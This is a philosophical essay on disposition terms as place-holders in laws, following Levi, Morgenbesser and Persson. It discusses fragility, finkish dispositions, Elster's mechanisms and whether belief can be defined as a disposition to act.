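D(x, t) means that x has the sure-fire disposition at time t, T(x, t) that someone tosses x at t, and L(x, t) that x lands heads or tails. In words, any object that has the disposition at the time someone tosses it lands heads or tails. Persson, who writes the coin law in symbols, adds a short interval to the last part because a coin takes time to fall. Levi's own, more general formula is that anything disposed to give response R to a trial of kind S does so whenever it undergoes such a trial.

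The explanation now has the form Hempel and Oppenheim described. This coin had the disposition, someone tossed it, and so it landed heads or tails.

The law is also purely general, meaning that it mentions no particular coin. Ryle accepted explanations that rest on a statement about a single thing, such as "this glass breaks whenever a stone hits it", even if nobody can derive the statement from a law about all things of some kind. The philosopher Alan Donagan concluded that such explanations differ from anything in Hempel's theory. Levi and Morgenbesser replied that Hempel and Oppenheim had already described statements of this sort, as general statements that contain the name of an individual. The difference was that Ryle didn't require a further law behind them. In contrast, "whatever is fragile breaks when a stone hits it" is a law, and someone who states it can still investigate what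 fragile things have in common.

### What a toss can establish

From the coin law, we can infer that a coin lacked the disposition if someone tosses it and it comes to rest on its edge, but we can't infer whether it had the disposition if it lands heads. A thick-edged coin might land heads or tails every time it is tossed and still lack the disposition, so we can't define the disposition by listing what a coin has done.

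Levi thought Carnap and many others were wrong to treat one positive trial as enough to establish a disposition. When an ordinary coin lands heads, the toss establishes that the coin has the *ability* to land heads. The coin still lacks a sure-fire disposition to land heads, which a two-headed coin has. On Levi's definition, a thing has the ability to give response R to a trial of kind S if and only if it lacks a sure-fire disposition not to give R. One success is therefore enough to prove an ability. To establish a disposition, inquirers can appeal to a theory they already accept, or they can generalise from a series of well-designed trials, knowing that the trials don't logically guarantee the conclusion.

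No experiment establishes the law, because inquirers adopt it together with the new word. But Levi denies that it is simply a definition. He says it differs from the other things an inquirer fully believes in how reluctant she should be to give it up. As long as "disposed to land heads or tails" holds a place in explanations, she needs the law, because the expression would have no use without it. Once a good theory of coins takes over that role, she can revise or drop the law without loss.

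Levi and Morgenbesser can therefore answer the worry that saying a glass broke because it was fragile explains nothing. On their account, the word "fragile" marks the place where future research should supply a description of the glass. Until then, the explanation is a poor one. It rules out some rival explanations, such as that the blow was hard enough to break anything, but it doesn't identify the structure that mattered.

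### Why not just say "other things being equal"?

An older way to rescue a generalisation that has exceptions is to attach a ceteris paribus clause. Persson's example is "ceteris paribus, all mammals give birth to live young", which a biologist can go on asserting after she hears about the platypus. Levi and Morgenbesser thought that the clause and the disposition word serve much the same purpose. Both are, in a phrase Persson quotes, "place-holders for unspecified standing conditions in purely general laws". But they differ in two ways.

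The first is that a ceteris paribus clause leaves open where the missing conditions are. They might be in the mammal, its surroundings or both. A disposition word locates them in the object. When we hear that fragile objects break under a light tap, we expect to improve the generalisation by studying the objects rather than the room they are in.

Persson shows the advantage of this with the crucian carp. When pike are present, it grows a deeper body within weeks, a change so large that biologists once took the two forms for separate species. Tench in the same waters don't change, so a promising first assumption is that the difference lies in the fish rather than in their surroundings. In 1992 the ecologists Christer Brönmark and Jeffrey Miner credited the crucian carp with a "morphological defence" that predators induce. This gave researchers something definite to investigate. They found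 that the carp responds to a chemical cue rather than to the sight of a pike, and that predators release the cue only when they have been eating fish.

However, Persson doubts that the biologists introduced this disposition because they lacked a law. In the 1830s a Swedish priest, C. U. Ekström, had already proposed that crucian carp grow deep-bodied where food is plentiful and stay slim where it is scarce. This seems to be true in natural waters. Lakes with pike have few crucian carp, so each has plenty to eat, while carp in ponds without pike are crowded and hungry. If Ekström's generalisation already covered both forms, Brönmark and Miner did not lack a law, and Persson thinks it more likely that they wanted to find out how the change comes about. A defender of Levi and Morgenbesser could answer that they did lack one, though not obviously. If Brönmark and Miner are right, a carp in a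 poor pond would grow deeper when someone introduced a fish-eating pike, and Ekström's generalisation would fail. Still, Persson's example makes it doubtful that people always introduce disposition words for the same reason.

Place-holders can also locate the missing conditions in an event. Levi mentions calling some tosses of a coin "heads-inducing" and others "tails-inducing". The coin is the same in both cases, so the phrase points to the speed and angle at which it left the thumb. But "heads-inducing" is no more informative about these than "fragile" is about molecules.

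The second difference between a disposition word and a ceteris paribus clause appears when people use the same expression in several laws. People who attach "other things being equal" to a law about mammals and to another about prices don't suppose that the same things have to be equal in both. But someone who says that fragile things break when tapped, and also that they crack when twisted, takes on a prima facie commitment to replace "fragile" with the same or similar conditions in both laws. The commitment is prima facie because it holds only until there is good evidence against it. Research might show, for example, that tapping breaks things and twisting cracks them because of quite different weaknesses. Levi and Morgenbesser allowed that people could then give up the search for a single set of conditions and still use the word in both laws. Persson describes another possible outcome,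 in which people lose faith in the word and decide that it had been covering two different properties.

The commitment explains why applying an old disposition word to a new phenomenon can be worthwhile. If a potter calls a new glaze fragile because it flakes under heat, she is proposing that whatever makes it flake also makes cups break, and other people can test whether she is right.

Levi and Morgenbesser say in a note that the kind of description that can serve as the replacement depends on the context. It doesn't have to describe microscopic structure, though their examples suggest otherwise, because fragility and magnetism have explanations of that kind.

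### Opium and the three situations

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. They applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. Philosophers have long used the joke against explanations that appeal to dispositions. It looks like a serious objection to Levi and Morgenbesser's account, since "the glass broke because it was fragile" has the same form as the candidate's answer.

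They replied that the same words can be harmless or objectionable, depending on what people know and what they claim. They distinguished three situations.

Suppose an apothecary notices that opium makes her patients sleep and that other bitter medicines don't. She says that opium has a power to cause sleep, and she begins to separate its ingredients. She knows of no basis for the power and doesn't claim that there is one. Levi and Morgenbesser saw nothing wrong with this *problem-raising* use of a disposition word. She has distinguished opium from the other medicines and given herself the task of looking for a basis for its power.

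Molière's candidate, in contrast, offers the dormitive virtue as the answer to why opium causes sleep. He claims that something in opium produces sleep, but he doesn't know what. Molière rightly mocks this use, which is *mystery-raising*. Levi and Morgenbesser thought that Ryle's account sometimes left disposition terms mystery-raising in the same way.

The third situation is *problem-solving*, in which someone has found a legitimate basis. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and pharmacologists later found the receptors it acts on in the nervous system. A doctor can now say that opium has a power to cause sleep and mean that it contains a substance with this known effect. The word "power" is harmless here because she could say the same thing without it.

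The boundary between the apothecary and the candidate is less clear than it first appears. A place-holder seems to need something whose place it holds, so the apothecary seems to claim that opium has some basis for its effect when she uses one. One reply is that people can look for something without believing that it exists. A man can search his house for a lost ring while thinking that he may have dropped it in the street. Levi made a similar point in 2003, when he described the mystery-raising speaker as someone who has no adequate theory of the disposition but is perfectly satisfied with explanations that appeal to it. The apothecary has to accept that the inquiry is worth pursuing, but she doesn't have to be certain that she will succeed.

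A word can also move from one situation to another as people learn more. Levi says it is harmless to call a toss heads-inducing as long as we think classical mechanics could supply a better description, even if we can never apply that description to an actual toss before we see the result. But if physicists concluded that the outcome was radically indeterministic, there would be no better description to look for, and anyone who still explained heads by calling the toss heads-inducing would be doing what the candidate did.

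Even the apothecary's use of the word has limits. Levi and Morgenbesser agreed with Ryle that causes and effects are events, so the tap, not the fragility, causes the break. They also denied that a change in a disposition can be a cause or an effect if we can describe the change only with a place-holder. This seems to conflict with ordinary explanations. For example, when a metal ring stays flat after someone squeezes it, a bystander might explain that it had lost its elasticity. We had assumed that the ring was elastic and that elastic rings spring back, which is inconsistent with what we saw. According to Levi and Morgenbesser, the bystander is telling us which assumption to give up, not naming a cause.

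Mellor objected to this denial, and Levi later conceded that he and Morgenbesser should have been a little more careful. Levi was willing to call such changes "stopgap" causes and effects, which seems right for the ring. The bystander's remark corrects a false assumption, but it also gives an engineer reason to ask what happened to the metal before the squeeze, and a good answer would name a cause.

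### Belief as a place-holder

Maya and Tom are leaving their office, and both have an umbrella by the door. Maya takes hers and Tom doesn't. Since people who leave a building with an umbrella at hand don't always take it, we need a way to mark those who do. Ordinary psychology marks them as people who believe that it is going to rain and want to stay dry.

These words can then take their place in the law that Levi and Morgenbesser assumed for the sake of discussion, which links beliefs, motives, environment and stimulus to an act. For Maya its letters stand for the following:

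| | In the schema | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | Beliefs | She believes that it is going to rain |
| **M** | Motives | She wants to stay dry |
| **E** | Environment | Her umbrella is by the door |
| **S** | Stimulus | It is time to go home |
| **A** | Act | She takes the umbrella |

In the notation of the coin law, this becomes:

*∀x ∀t [(B(x, t) ∧ M(x, t) ∧ E(x, t) ∧ S(x, t)) → A(x, t)]*

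The clock striking six corresponds to the blow on the glass, and Maya's belief and wish together correspond to structure K. Both "believes that it is going to rain" and "wants to stay dry" stand for conditions in Maya that nobody can yet specify. A separate letter represents the surroundings, so the belief belongs to Maya, as fragility belongs to the glass.

It follows that behaviour does not define belief. The law is one-way, like the coin law. Maya might take her umbrella because she has promised to lend it to someone, so her act doesn't prove that she expects rain. Tom's case allows a firmer inference, but not to a single conclusion. If the law is true, and he had an umbrella at hand when it was time to go, then he lacked either the belief or the wish:

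*¬A → (¬B ∨ ¬M), given E and S*

This does not lead back into Ryle's circle, because the law is not meant to define either word. One law can contain two unspecified conditions, as one equation can contain two unknowns, and we separate them by collecting more evidence. If a friend offers Tom a large sum to arrive home dry and he still leaves the umbrella behind, he probably doesn't expect rain.

The schema also makes explicit that a belief explains an action only in combination with a motive. We could name one trial and one response for the sure-fire coin, but the belief that it is going to rain leads to different acts depending on the motive. If someone says only that Maya took her umbrella because she expected rain, we assume she wanted to stay dry.

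The commitment to a common replacement matters because the belief combines with many motives and so occurs in many laws. We say that Maya brings in the washing, moves a party indoors and tells her sister to expect rain, all because of the same belief. On Braithwaite's formula, these are different ways of acting as if it were going to rain. On Levi and Morgenbesser's account, it is reasonable to assume that one condition in Maya is involved in all of them, though this could turn out to be false. Psychologists might find that what she tells her sister depends on one condition and what she does with the washing depends on another. They would then have to decide whether to keep the word "believes" for both.

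Stakes are less of a problem for this schema than for Braithwaite's account. The schema does not specify which act follows from a given belief, so it can allow Ann to keep her belief about the noon train while she takes the small bet and refuses the large one.

But this also makes the schema less informative. Ramsey's definition lets us work out what the chicken believes, because the content of its belief is whatever condition makes its action succeed. The letter B in the schema doesn't explain why the condition in Maya is a belief about rain rather than, say, the office roof. A supporter of Levi and Morgenbesser could either add Ramsey's rule for content, which would bring back questions about desires and stakes, or leave the explanation of content to the theory that eventually replaces the word.

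The analysis is provisional for two reasons. First, the law has exceptions. Maya may believe that it is going to rain and want to stay dry, but forget her umbrella because the telephone rings. So the law needs a ceteris paribus clause in addition to its two place-holders. Second, "believes" is meant to be replaced, at least in scientific explanations, by a description of the conditions it stands for. It is too early to say what these conditions are, and the account is compatible with a wide range of discoveries. They might be states of the brain, or states that a psychological theory describes without mentioning the brain.

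Many people will think this underrates ordinary explanations, since we already understand why Maya took her umbrella, and knowing more about her brain might not help. Levi discussed a related case in 2003. Some philosophers treat rationality as a disposition to follow the principles of rational belief, desire and choice, and use it to explain people's behaviour. Donald Davidson did so, but he also denied that any laws connect the mental with the physical in a way that would reduce psychology to physics. Levi thought these two views fit badly together, because if nobody can ever integrate "is rational" into a wider theory of nature, explaining behaviour by rationality is like explaining sleep by a dormitive virtue. He preferred to give up the idea that principles of rationality explain behaviour.

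The same reasoning would apply to belief if nothing could ever replace the word. A defender of Davidson can reply that the two cases differ, because a person's beliefs and desires show what made her action attractive to her, while a dormitive virtue doesn't. That difference is real, and it supports the claim that people learn something when they hear of Maya's belief. But it doesn't show that they have learned why she took an umbrella when Tom, who may also have had a good reason to take one, did not. On Levi and Morgenbesser's account, the word "believes" leaves that question for further inquiry.

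### Which words are dispositional?

Levi and Morgenbesser agreed with Goodman that a word can be dispositional in one context and not in another. So did the American philosopher W. V. Quine in *Word and Object* (1960). The three accounts differ over which feature of the context makes a word dispositional.

For Goodman, a philosopher chooses a basic vocabulary of words for what actually happens to things, and other words count as dispositional relative to that vocabulary. Quine, as Levi and Morgenbesser read him, makes a word dispositional relative to a particular response, so "soluble" is dispositional relative to dissolving. Levi and Morgenbesser instead made whether a word is dispositional depend on the terms that inquirers may use to specify a replacement for it. "Soluble" is dispositional for people who are still looking for a description of the conditions it stands for, in terms that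 their inquiry accepts.

The differences become clear once chemists explain that sugar dissolves because water molecules pull sugar molecules away from the lump. "Soluble" is still outside Goodman's basic vocabulary if that vocabulary contains only words such as "dissolves", and it is still dispositional relative to dissolving, as Quine requires. But by Levi and Morgenbesser's test, it has become an ordinary theoretical term for chemists who accept descriptions of molecules, because they now have the explanation they were looking for. It was still a place-holder for a chemist of 1700, who used the same word for the same substance.

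This proposal can explain why a vase's fragility seems more mysterious than its size or shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goodman found dispositions "ethereal", but shape also has consequences for what a thing would do. A cubical box, for example, would not roll far if someone pushed it. If reference to possible behaviour were the source of the mystery, "cubical" ought to be mysterious too. On Levi and Morgenbesser's account, it isn't mysterious because it is already an acceptable word for the conditions that explain why the box doesn't roll far.

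Critics may object that a lump of sugar doesn't change when chemists learn more, so a distinction that depends on their knowledge can't be a distinction between kinds of property. Levi agrees and says he isn't trying to distinguish kinds of property. Sugar was soluble in 1700, and a word can be true of a thing even when nobody knows how to replace the word. The change is in how inquirers can use the word. In this respect Levi is as much a realist about dispositions as Mellor, who disagrees with him on much else.

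Levi finds it harder to say when a replacement is good enough, and admits that he has no fixed answer. Inquirers should fully believe the new theory, and it should meet the demands of their research programme, which vary between programmes. Levi regards adopting a programme as a commitment to certain values, which inquirers can revise as they learn how far the programme can succeed. Two groups could therefore agree about all the chemistry of sugar and still disagree over whether "soluble" is a place-holder, because one wants a deeper explanation than the other.

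Levi and Morgenbesser cite two earlier discussions of what underlies a disposition. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language*, compared the meaning of a word with coffee's power to stimulate, which is based on the drink's chemistry. C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), argued that when we explain fragility by the behaviour of tiny particles, we still say that the particles obey certain laws, and so ascribe further causal properties to them. In his view, physics could never eliminate every disposition by describing smaller and smaller parts.

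Levi and Morgenbesser replied that it is pointless to speak of a disposition to obey a law once the law is purely general and the explanation can't be taken any further. We introduce disposition words because an explanation is incomplete, and here nothing is missing. They added that particles could still have dispositions, because physicists may not have reached laws of that kind.

Psychologists are much further from that stage, and they may disagree about how close they are. One who accepts laws that mention memory and attention could accept a description of Maya in those terms as a replacement for "believes that it is going to rain". A colleague who wants every explanation to end in the activity of nerve cells would regard "remembers" and "attends" as more place-holders.

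## What if something stops the disposition from showing?

Ryle, Goodman and Quine all thought that to call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, countless others assumed the same. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis. His version includes a time because things gain and lose dispositions. It says that a thing is disposed at time *t* to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at *t*.

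Lewis thought the analysis was false. The philosopher C. B. Martin had found a counterexample, which circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994. Levi and Morgenbesser never accepted the analysis, since they treated a disposition word as a place-holder in a law instead of defining it. But their law also connects a disposition with what happens in a trial, so Martin's example is a problem for them too.

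### A wire with a circuit-breaker

Glass-blowers can make a new joint less fragile by annealing it. In principle anything could remove a disposition, including the stimulus that would normally trigger it. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if its own stimulus would remove it.

Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. But the conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is false. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact. The conditional is then true, although the wire lacks the disposition.

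A defender of the analysis can ask how fast the device works. If the wire stays live for a moment after contact, current should flow during that moment. If the wire goes dead at the instant of contact, the device works faster than ordinary causes do, and we may not trust our judgement about such a strange case. Lewis avoided both problems by using a fast circuit-breaker and a response that takes time, such as delivering a fatal shock. Suppose this takes half a second. When someone closes the circuit, current begins to flow, but the breaker cuts it off after a twentieth of a second. The wire was live when the circuit closed, but it didn't deliver the fatal shock.

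Another defence is that the wire has a compound disposition. It is disposed to deliver the shock, but also to lose that disposition when someone closes the circuit, and perhaps we should judge it by the combination. Lewis replied with an example in which the protection is entirely external. A sorcerer is fond of one glass from a production line. He does nothing to it, but is ready to cast a spell that will toughen it as soon as anything strikes it. The glass would not break, yet it is exactly like the unprotected glasses from the same line, which are fragile. Lewis held that things that are alike in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

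He therefore revised the analysis. On his view, a glass is fragile if it has some property, such as a certain molecular structure, that, together with a blow, would make the glass break if the glass kept the property long enough. The sorcerer's glass is fragile by this definition, because the spell would save it only by removing the property.

### Antidotes and maskers

Other kinds of interference leave the disposition in place. An antidote can save someone who swallows poison by changing her body so that the poison can't do its usual damage, but the poison is as poisonous as before. Similarly, most people would say that a glass in thick packing material is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops the box. Philosophers call the packing a masker, though some use "antidote" for both cases.

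Lewis's revised analysis does not handle the packed glass so easily, because the glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break. One response, which Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended, is that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. This saves even the simple analysis, but it implies that putting a glass in a box changes one of its dispositions. Lewis leaned towards a similar answer about packing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is hard to reconcile with what he said about the sorcerer, since the packed glass, too, is exactly like an unpacked one.

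The interference can also come from within. Persson borrows an example from George Molnar, who suggested that King Midas still had the ability to nourish himself, but that his power to turn everything he touched into gold masked it.

### Levi's match

In *Real Metaphysics*, Levi rejects the simple analysis because he thinks that "this match is disposed to light" is true or false, but "if someone struck this match, it would light" is neither. This objection doesn't depend on finks. On his view, the conditional expresses a judgement that depends on what the speaker fully believes. She supposes that someone strikes the match, giving up as few of her other beliefs as she can, and asserts the conditional if she can then rule out the match failing to light.

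A belief about a disposition usually supports such a judgement, but Levi denies that the belief entails the judgement. In his example, an inquirer is certain that a match has a sure-fire disposition to light when struck in the right conditions, and that Bill Clinton did not strike it. When she supposes that he did, she has to change some of her beliefs, and she may drop the belief about the disposition for the sake of the supposition. Perhaps she thinks that Clinton only strikes duds. She then judges that if Clinton had struck this match, it would not have lit, while she continues to believe that it has the disposition. The match isn't finkish, because she does not think that Clinton's striking it would change it.

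Levi has another argument against theories like Lewis's own. Lewis held that a conditional is true if, among the possible situations where its first part holds, its second part holds in those most similar to the actual situation. Levi imagines a coin that is able to land heads when tossed, but has a sure-fire disposition to land tails when Sidney Morgenbesser tosses it. Morgenbesser tosses it, and it lands tails. The actual situation is then the most similar one in which someone tosses the coin, so on Lewis's theory it is false that the coin might have landed heads if someone tossed it. But the coin was able to land heads when tossed, so Levi concludes that statements about abilities and dispositions can't be equivalent to conditionals of this kind.

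Someone who agrees with Lewis about conditionals could reply that "if someone tossed it" is too vague, and that we should specify who tosses it. But Levi wants to say what a coin can do on a toss without settling how any particular toss works. We can say a coin is able to land heads even if the exact speed and angle of this toss guarantee tails.

### Does the wire lose its disposition or only its guarantee?

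Under Levi's own law, anything with a sure-fire disposition responds whenever it undergoes the stimulus. This law is still open to counterexamples. Suppose that at noon the wire has the sure-fire disposition to deliver the fatal shock when someone closes the circuit, and that someone closes it at noon. The law implies that the wire delivers the shock, but the breaker prevents it. So we must give up either the law or the claim that the wire had the disposition. A dead wire that becomes live on contact is not a counterexample, because Levi's one-way law allows something to respond to the stimulus without having the disposition.

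Levi thinks inquirers need the law as long as "D" is a place-holder. He concludes that there are no finkish dispositions at this stage, and that they become possible only once a theory has taken over the word's role. Levi doesn't discuss the wire, but Persson applies his view to it. When we learn about the circuit-breaker, we withdraw the claim that the wire had the disposition.

Persson agrees that we should withdraw something, but only the claim that the disposition was sure-fire. The wire was disposed to deliver the shock and the breaker was disposed to stop it. These dispositions belong to different objects, and he thinks most people would say they can coexist.

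Persson's description seems more natural. An electrician who finds a breaker on a circuit doesn't decide that she was wrong about the wire. But Levi has a better answer than a flat denial, based on a further rule he adopts for sure-fire dispositions. If a thing is disposed to respond to S, it is also disposed to respond to S together with any other condition T. Without this rule, "sure-fire" would not mean much. So a match with a sure-fire disposition to light when struck would also have to light when struck without oxygen. Levi supposes that most of us think no ordinary match is like that. An ordinary match has a sure-fire disposition to light when struck *under conditions C*, where C includes the presence of oxygen and other things we can't fully list.

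The same treatment works for the wire. No wire has a sure-fire disposition to deliver the shock whenever someone closes the circuit, because a fast enough breaker would stop any wire from delivering it. But this wire, like any other from the same drum, has a sure-fire disposition to deliver the shock when someone closes the circuit and nothing cuts off the current. Levi therefore doesn't have to say that fitting a breaker changes the wire, whereas Choi and Gundersen do say that packing changes the glass.

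On this reading, Levi and Persson disagree less about the wire than they seem to. Levi keeps a law without exceptions and narrows the stimulus, whereas Persson keeps the simple stimulus and allows exceptions. Each choice has a drawback. Levi's is that if he can't say what belongs in C, his law may mean only that the wire delivers the shock unless it doesn't. He admits that "ceteris paribus" would do as well as "under conditions C", and he and Morgenbesser had already granted in 1964 that almost every disposition word needs such a clause. But they also claimed that a disposition word has the advantage of locating the unknown conditions in the object. Breakers are outside the object, so Levi needs the clause as well as the disposition word.

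Persson has to explain what a disposition is if it isn't sure-fire. We can't deduce anything about the shock from the statements that the wire has such a disposition and that someone closed the circuit, so there is no covering law explanation. Levi would say that only an ability remains. But an ordinary coin has the ability to land heads, and nobody would call it disposed to do so. Persson needs something stronger than an ability and weaker than a guarantee. People do say that one cup is more fragile than another, which suggests that there is such a thing, because a sure-fire disposition doesn't come in degrees.

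Persson also thinks that Levi makes inquirers wait too long to accept finks and maskers. On Levi's account, they can do so only after they have replaced the place-holder with an explanation. Persson thinks they should be able to do so soon after they introduce the disposition word. The history of medicine seems to support him, since doctors used antidotes long before anyone understood how poisons work. Levi could describe those doctors as filling in conditions C, but they would have said that they had found something to counteract a poison.

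### A work in progress

Levi changed his view of what should eventually replace a disposition word between 1964 and 2003. In his 1964 article with Morgenbesser, the usual replacement is a description of the basis of the disposition, such as "the micro-structure of fragile objects". They sorted uses of disposition words by whether anyone knew of such a basis. By 2003 Levi asked instead whether inquirers had integrated the word into a theory they fully believed and found adequate for explanation.

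Persson thinks this is probably an improvement, though he finds "integration" harder to understand than the search for a hidden structure. His example of the crucian carp, a fish that grows a deeper body when pike are near, shows why the broader idea is useful. Biologists have investigated how well a deep body protects a carp and how the size of prey affects the way pike hunt. They have also tried to explain why carp don't grow deep bodies all the time by studying the disadvantages of a deep body and how the danger from predators varies. This work connects the carp's defence with theories of evolution and feeding. Little of it concerns the carp's microscopic structure, but biologists plainly understand the defence better than they did.

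Levi summed up his view in the slogan "The reality of dispositions is a work in progress". The slogan uses "real" in a demanding sense, in which only words that have stopped being place-holders stand for real properties. Levi also thought that dispositions are "as real as can be" in the sense that things either have them or lack them, so on his view a glass doesn't become more fragile as physics advances.

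Mellor also required that a real property show itself in more than one way, and that two things that differ in one property also differ in another. Levi replied that a place-holder may fail this test, but many pass it. Fragile things crack as well as shatter, for example, and people could say so before they had any theory of fragility. So passing Mellor's test does not show that the disposition has been fully explained. Oddly, whether a property is real in Levi's sense depends on what inquirers know and want to explain, and he accepted that this would not satisfy Mellor.

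### Elster's mechanisms

The social theorist Jon Elster offered a way to explain events without the laws that cause Levi trouble. He thought that history and the social sciences have very few laws, but he didn't want to settle for telling stories. He placed mechanisms, which are recognisable causal patterns, between laws and stories. A mechanism is one way in which *p* can lead to *q*, but Elster allows that *q* sometimes won't follow, whereas under a law it always would.

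Elster's mechanisms often come in opposing pairs. Some people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour, while others want something more because it is forbidden. In what Elster calls type A cases, only one of the pair operates, and we can't predict which. In type B cases, both operate, and we can't predict the combined result. For example, a hungry carp near a pike has reason both to look for food and to hide, and it is hard to predict how much it will do of each. Persson observes that finks, antidotes and maskers all fit type A, so Elster can accept them from the start.

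Levi thought that Elster "has things backwards". In his view, Elster's mechanisms are much like dispositions, which allow us to state laws rather than replace them. People who respond to bad news in different ways differ in some respect, and a disposition word is a placeholder for that difference until someone can describe it. If we stop expecting a better description, the explanation becomes as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

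The pairs make this a serious worry, because whatever a disappointed person does, there is a mechanism to cite afterwards. But Levi's criticism doesn't quite fit Elster, who said that mechanisms are not desirable in themselves and that we use them for lack of anything better. Fagan (2013), in *Social mechanisms and explanatory pluralism*, cites a later statement by Elster that explaining an event means showing it is an instance of a general causal pattern, which may be a law or a mechanism depending on what we know at the time. That is close to Levi's view that a disposition word serves until we know more. They still disagree, mainly about whether social scientists can expect to do better.

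Persson thinks biologists spoke of the carp's "morphological defence" to find out how the change happens, not because they lacked a law. This view fits Elster's account better than Levi's, but the biologists' later work also resembles what Levi recommends. Suppose they had started from the law that any carp with this defence grows deeper when exposed to a pike. A carp that shares a pond with pike that eat only crayfish would be an exception. As Persson would expect, the biologists did not conclude that such a carp had no defence. But they removed the exception, rather than simply accepting it, by narrowing the stimulus to the chemical cue from fish-eating predators.

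Persson considered whether Levi and Elster might be answering different questions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished explaining an event by what led up to it from explaining it by what it consisted in. An aeroplane dropped a bomb on Hiroshima, which helps explain the city's destruction in the first way. The explosion was a chain reaction in a critical mass of uranium, which helps explain it in the second way. Perhaps Levi's laws belong to the first kind of explanation and Elster's mechanisms to the second, and a full explanation needs both. But the critical mass may instead explain why the bomb was explosive, while the chain reaction explains the explosion itself. Persson thinks the two kinds of explanation fit together in some cases and not in others. If they never did, Levi would be worse off than Elster, because an account of what goes on inside a thing could not then improve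 his explanation of what it does.

### A fear of spiders

Both of Martin's cases have counterparts in belief. Engel describes speaking loudly without noticing until someone tells him. He did not believe he was speaking loudly until then. But if someone had asked him earlier, the question would probably have made him notice, and he would have said yes, much as the dead wire becomes live on contact. The simple analysis wrongly implies that he believed it all along, but Levi's one-way law does not.

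Engel's other example is someone, say Leo, who believes that spiders are awful but becomes disposed to believe the opposite as soon as he meets one. If the test is how he would act on meeting a spider, the simple analysis implies that he never believed spiders are awful. But Leo may have paid someone to clear his cellar of spiders and refused to rent a cottage in the woods, and his belief is the obvious explanation. Lewis could say that Leo has the belief, because he has some internal property that would make him recoil from a spider if the encounter didn't remove that property.

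Persson would presumably say that Leo had the belief but that it was not a sure-fire disposition to recoil. If Levi treated Leo as Persson thinks he would treat the wire, he would have to withdraw the claim that Leo had the belief, and could no longer use it to explain what Leo did about the cellar. Levi could avoid this by considering when Leo had the belief, because his law concerns what people do while they have a belief. If the sight of the spider changes Leo's mind before he would have recoiled, he stops believing that spiders are awful before the time comes to act on that belief, and the law has no exception.

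Such cases, which Engel calls odd, are common with beliefs, because an occasion to act on a belief is often also an occasion to find out that it is false. A man who thinks there is milk in the fridge is disposed to pour some when he opens the door. He opens it, sees an empty shelf and pours nothing. Nobody would say that he never believed there was milk, since that belief is why he went to the kitchen.

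Leo's case would be stranger if his belief came back every time the spider left. For years, he would dread spiders when they were absent and like them when they were present, without either attitude affecting the other. Persson could still say that Leo has a lasting belief, which a spider's presence suspends. Levi could say that Leo keeps losing one belief and gaining another. Leo's behaviour would fit both descriptions, so a psychologist would have to find out what changes in Leo when the spider appears, and what stays the same, to choose between them.

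## Can someone act as if a claim were true without believing it?

Finks and maskers stop people from acting on what they believe. Conversely, people often act as if a claim were true without believing it. Braithwaite's formula equates belief with a disposition to act as if a claim were true, so some of these people seem to count as believers under it.

### Going to the rally

In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, the philosopher Hacker gives an example from Stalin's Russia, where it was rational to speak and act as if Stalin were a benevolent leader, whatever one thought of him. A frightened citizen may keep up this act for decades, much longer than a stage performance or a single lie, so her disposition is as steady as a believer's. Hacker adds that people decide to act as if something is true precisely when they don't believe it. A scientist, for instance, may proceed as if a hypothesis were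 true in order to refute it.

The best reply is to ask what Olga wants. Suppose she goes to every rally in Stalin's honour because she wants to stay out of prison, though she would rather spend her evenings at home.

| | Stalin is benevolent | Stalin punishes people who stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Olga goes to the rally** | Safe, evening wasted | Safe, evening wasted |
| **Olga stays at home** | Safe, evening free | Arrested |

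Going is the better choice only if Stalin punishes people who stay away. If we infer her belief from the conditions under which her action is useful, as Ramsey did with the chicken, she believes that Stalin is dangerous. The same reply works for an actor playing a man trapped in a fire. If the theatre were really burning, finishing his speech would not save him, so he isn't doing what would satisfy his desires if there were a fire.

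Cautious people are a harder case. A farmer has unloaded his shotgun and believes it is empty, but he still never points it at anyone. This care would save a life if the gun were loaded, and it takes almost no effort. His behaviour therefore looks just as it would if he believed the gun was loaded. The natural explanation is that he isn't quite certain and that a mistake would be terrible. Ann's large bet on her train raised the same problem, and defining belief by behaviour solves it no better here.

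Olga's case is not a counterexample to Levi and Morgenbesser's place-holder account. Their law lets us infer acts from beliefs and motives, but not the reverse, so her going to rallies doesn't imply that she believes the claim.

### Thin ice

Ryle's example was the belief that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this readily says so and agrees when others say so. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Ryle called such a disposition multi-track because it shows in many ways.

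But someone who believes the ice is thin need not do any of these things. The woman who wanted her worst enemy dead told him to walk across, and a skater who would enjoy seeing people fall in gives no warning. Other beliefs matter as much as desires. Someone who thinks the water underneath is only ankle-deep may skate boldly on ice she believes is thin. Roderick Chisholm made the general point in 1957 with the example of a man called Geronimo, who believes his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes. Geronimo is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has roughly the right idea of how to get there. So no list of acts, however long, describes what everyone with a given belief is disposed to do.

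The obvious repair is to mention the desires and other beliefs in the definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, a paper on whether things can go well or badly for AI systems, quote two influential attempts. Robert Stalnaker, in 1984, defined belief and desire together. In slightly different words, his definitions are:

*A person believes p if and only if she is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where p and her other beliefs were true.*

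*A person desires p if and only if she is disposed to do what would tend to bring p about in a world where her beliefs were true.*

Ruth Barcan Marcus kept closer to Braithwaite in 1990:

*A person believes p if and only if, in certain circumstances, which include her desires and needs as well as her surroundings, she is disposed to act as if p obtained.*

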